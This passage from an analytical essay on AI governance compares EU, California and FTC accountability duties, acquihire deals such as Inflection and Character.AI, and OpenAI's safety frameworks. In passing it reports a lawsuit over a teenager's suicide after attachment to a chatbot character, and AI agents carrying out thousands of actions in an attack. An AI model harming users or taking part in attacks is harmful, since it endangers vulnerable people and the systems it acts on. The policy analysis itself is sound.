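Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk uses such as benefits and credit from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Systems already in use by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by a later deadline. The long-running systems most likely to have lost their owners will therefore be among the last that the Act covers.

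The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer has to assign each of these within the organisation and describe the assignments in a safety framework, which it sends to the Commission's AI Office along with any updates.

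The code also describes an arrangement that satisfies this commitment, in which the executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk work must not also run research or product development. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, but this does not prove a breach, because the company may have given the monitoring role to someone else. OpenAI's staff and users can only guess who holds that role, but the AI Office can ask.

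California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must include the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. They must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation.

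SB 53 doesn't require a named owner or notice of a reorganisation. But if a company's framework assigns a task to a particular team, abolishing that team could force the company to publish a revision or leave it in breach. A company can avoid this by describing its governance in general terms.

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated this law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

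| Rule | Named person | Current record | Notice of a reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The committee's first chair | Annual public report and regular meetings | Yes, for control of the company and the committee's powers |
| FTC order on Twitter | Qualified employees and a certifying manager | Written programme, with outside assessments | Yes, within 14 days of a merger or sale |
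| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but users must assign people to oversight | Accountability framework and public database entry | No |
| EU code of practice | No, roles only | Safety framework held by the AI Office | Indirectly, through updates |
| California's SB 53 | No | Published framework, reviewed each year | Only if it materially changes the framework |

None of these duties links a named individual to each area of the business, as Britain's Senior Managers regime does. Only two require notice of a corporate restructuring, and each binds a single company that had already attracted a regulator's attention.

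### Hiring the staff and leaving the product

Some deals move almost everything from one company to another except the legal duties. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the start-up Inflection AI, and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company with a new chief executive and kept its chatbot, Pi.

After Microsoft hired most of the people who knew how Pi behaved, Inflection still owed Pi's users whatever it had promised them, and it was still the company they would sue. Inflection's new managers had the authority to change Pi and could be named as its owners on the first day, but they would need much longer to learn how it behaved. A conventional acquisition might have kept Pi, the duties to its users and its engineers in one company, though the buyer could also have shut Pi down.

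Competition regulators can treat such a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring the team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition. The authority was examining the effect on the market, so it had no reason to ask who would look after Pi.

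In August 2024, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Google licensed the company's technology and hired some of its staff, including the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021. Most employees stayed at Character.AI, and its top lawyer became interim chief executive.

That October Megan Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after forming an attachment to one of the app's characters. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google.

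The boy died in February 2024, six months before the hiring deal. The claims against Google therefore rested largely on the founders' earlier work there and on help Google allegedly gave the start-up. They did not depend on the idea that a company inherits a product's liabilities by hiring the people who made it.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. In February Tech Justice Law, a legal group that campaigns against harmful technology, still listed her case and a similar one in Texas as active. A settlement leaves the legal question open. A family harmed by the app today could clearly sue Character.AI, but it is less clear whether the founders or Google would be liable for decisions made after their involvement with the product ended.

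When it negotiates such a deal, the start-up could reduce the loss of knowledge by asking for a tested handover before the engineers leave, and for them to spend two days a month on the old product for a year afterwards. Users take no part in the negotiation, so the start-up would need its own reason to ask for this, such as the fear of being sued when nobody is left who can explain what happened.

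### Penalties and rewritten promises

A legal duty can establish who must pay after harm, but the payment may be too small to change how a large company arranges its staff. In the Hugging Face case, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack. If a court counted each action as a violation, which is only one possible method, each defendant would owe about $42.5m. That is about 0.02 per cent of the value of the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, which is worth nearly $200bn. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more.

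The threat of legal action can still shape behaviour before anything goes wrong. A duty written into law gives a cautious employee something to cite, as it did for the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed and probably for the security employees at Twitter. This works only if the employee knows about the duty and is still at the company.

A company's voluntary promises are weaker because the company can rewrite them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explains how it decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated it by September 2026, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The document still described the company's structure before the restructuring and did not mention the safety committee's negotiated power to stop a model.

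In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the older framework. It leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. It also largely covers models released to the public, whereas the older framework covers those used inside the company as well. Under the older framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The newer framework does not give the group that job, so OpenAI could reorganise or abolish the group without departing from the document that SB 53 makes enforceable.

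OpenAI has not withdrawn the older framework, and followed it in at least one respect when it paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. A company also has an understandable reason to include only commitments it is certain it can meet in a document that carries penalties. A law that enforces whatever companies publish can therefore encourage them to publish less. SB 53 could counter this by specifying some of the contents itself, such as the position responsible for each safety decision and a deadline for reporting any change in who holds it.
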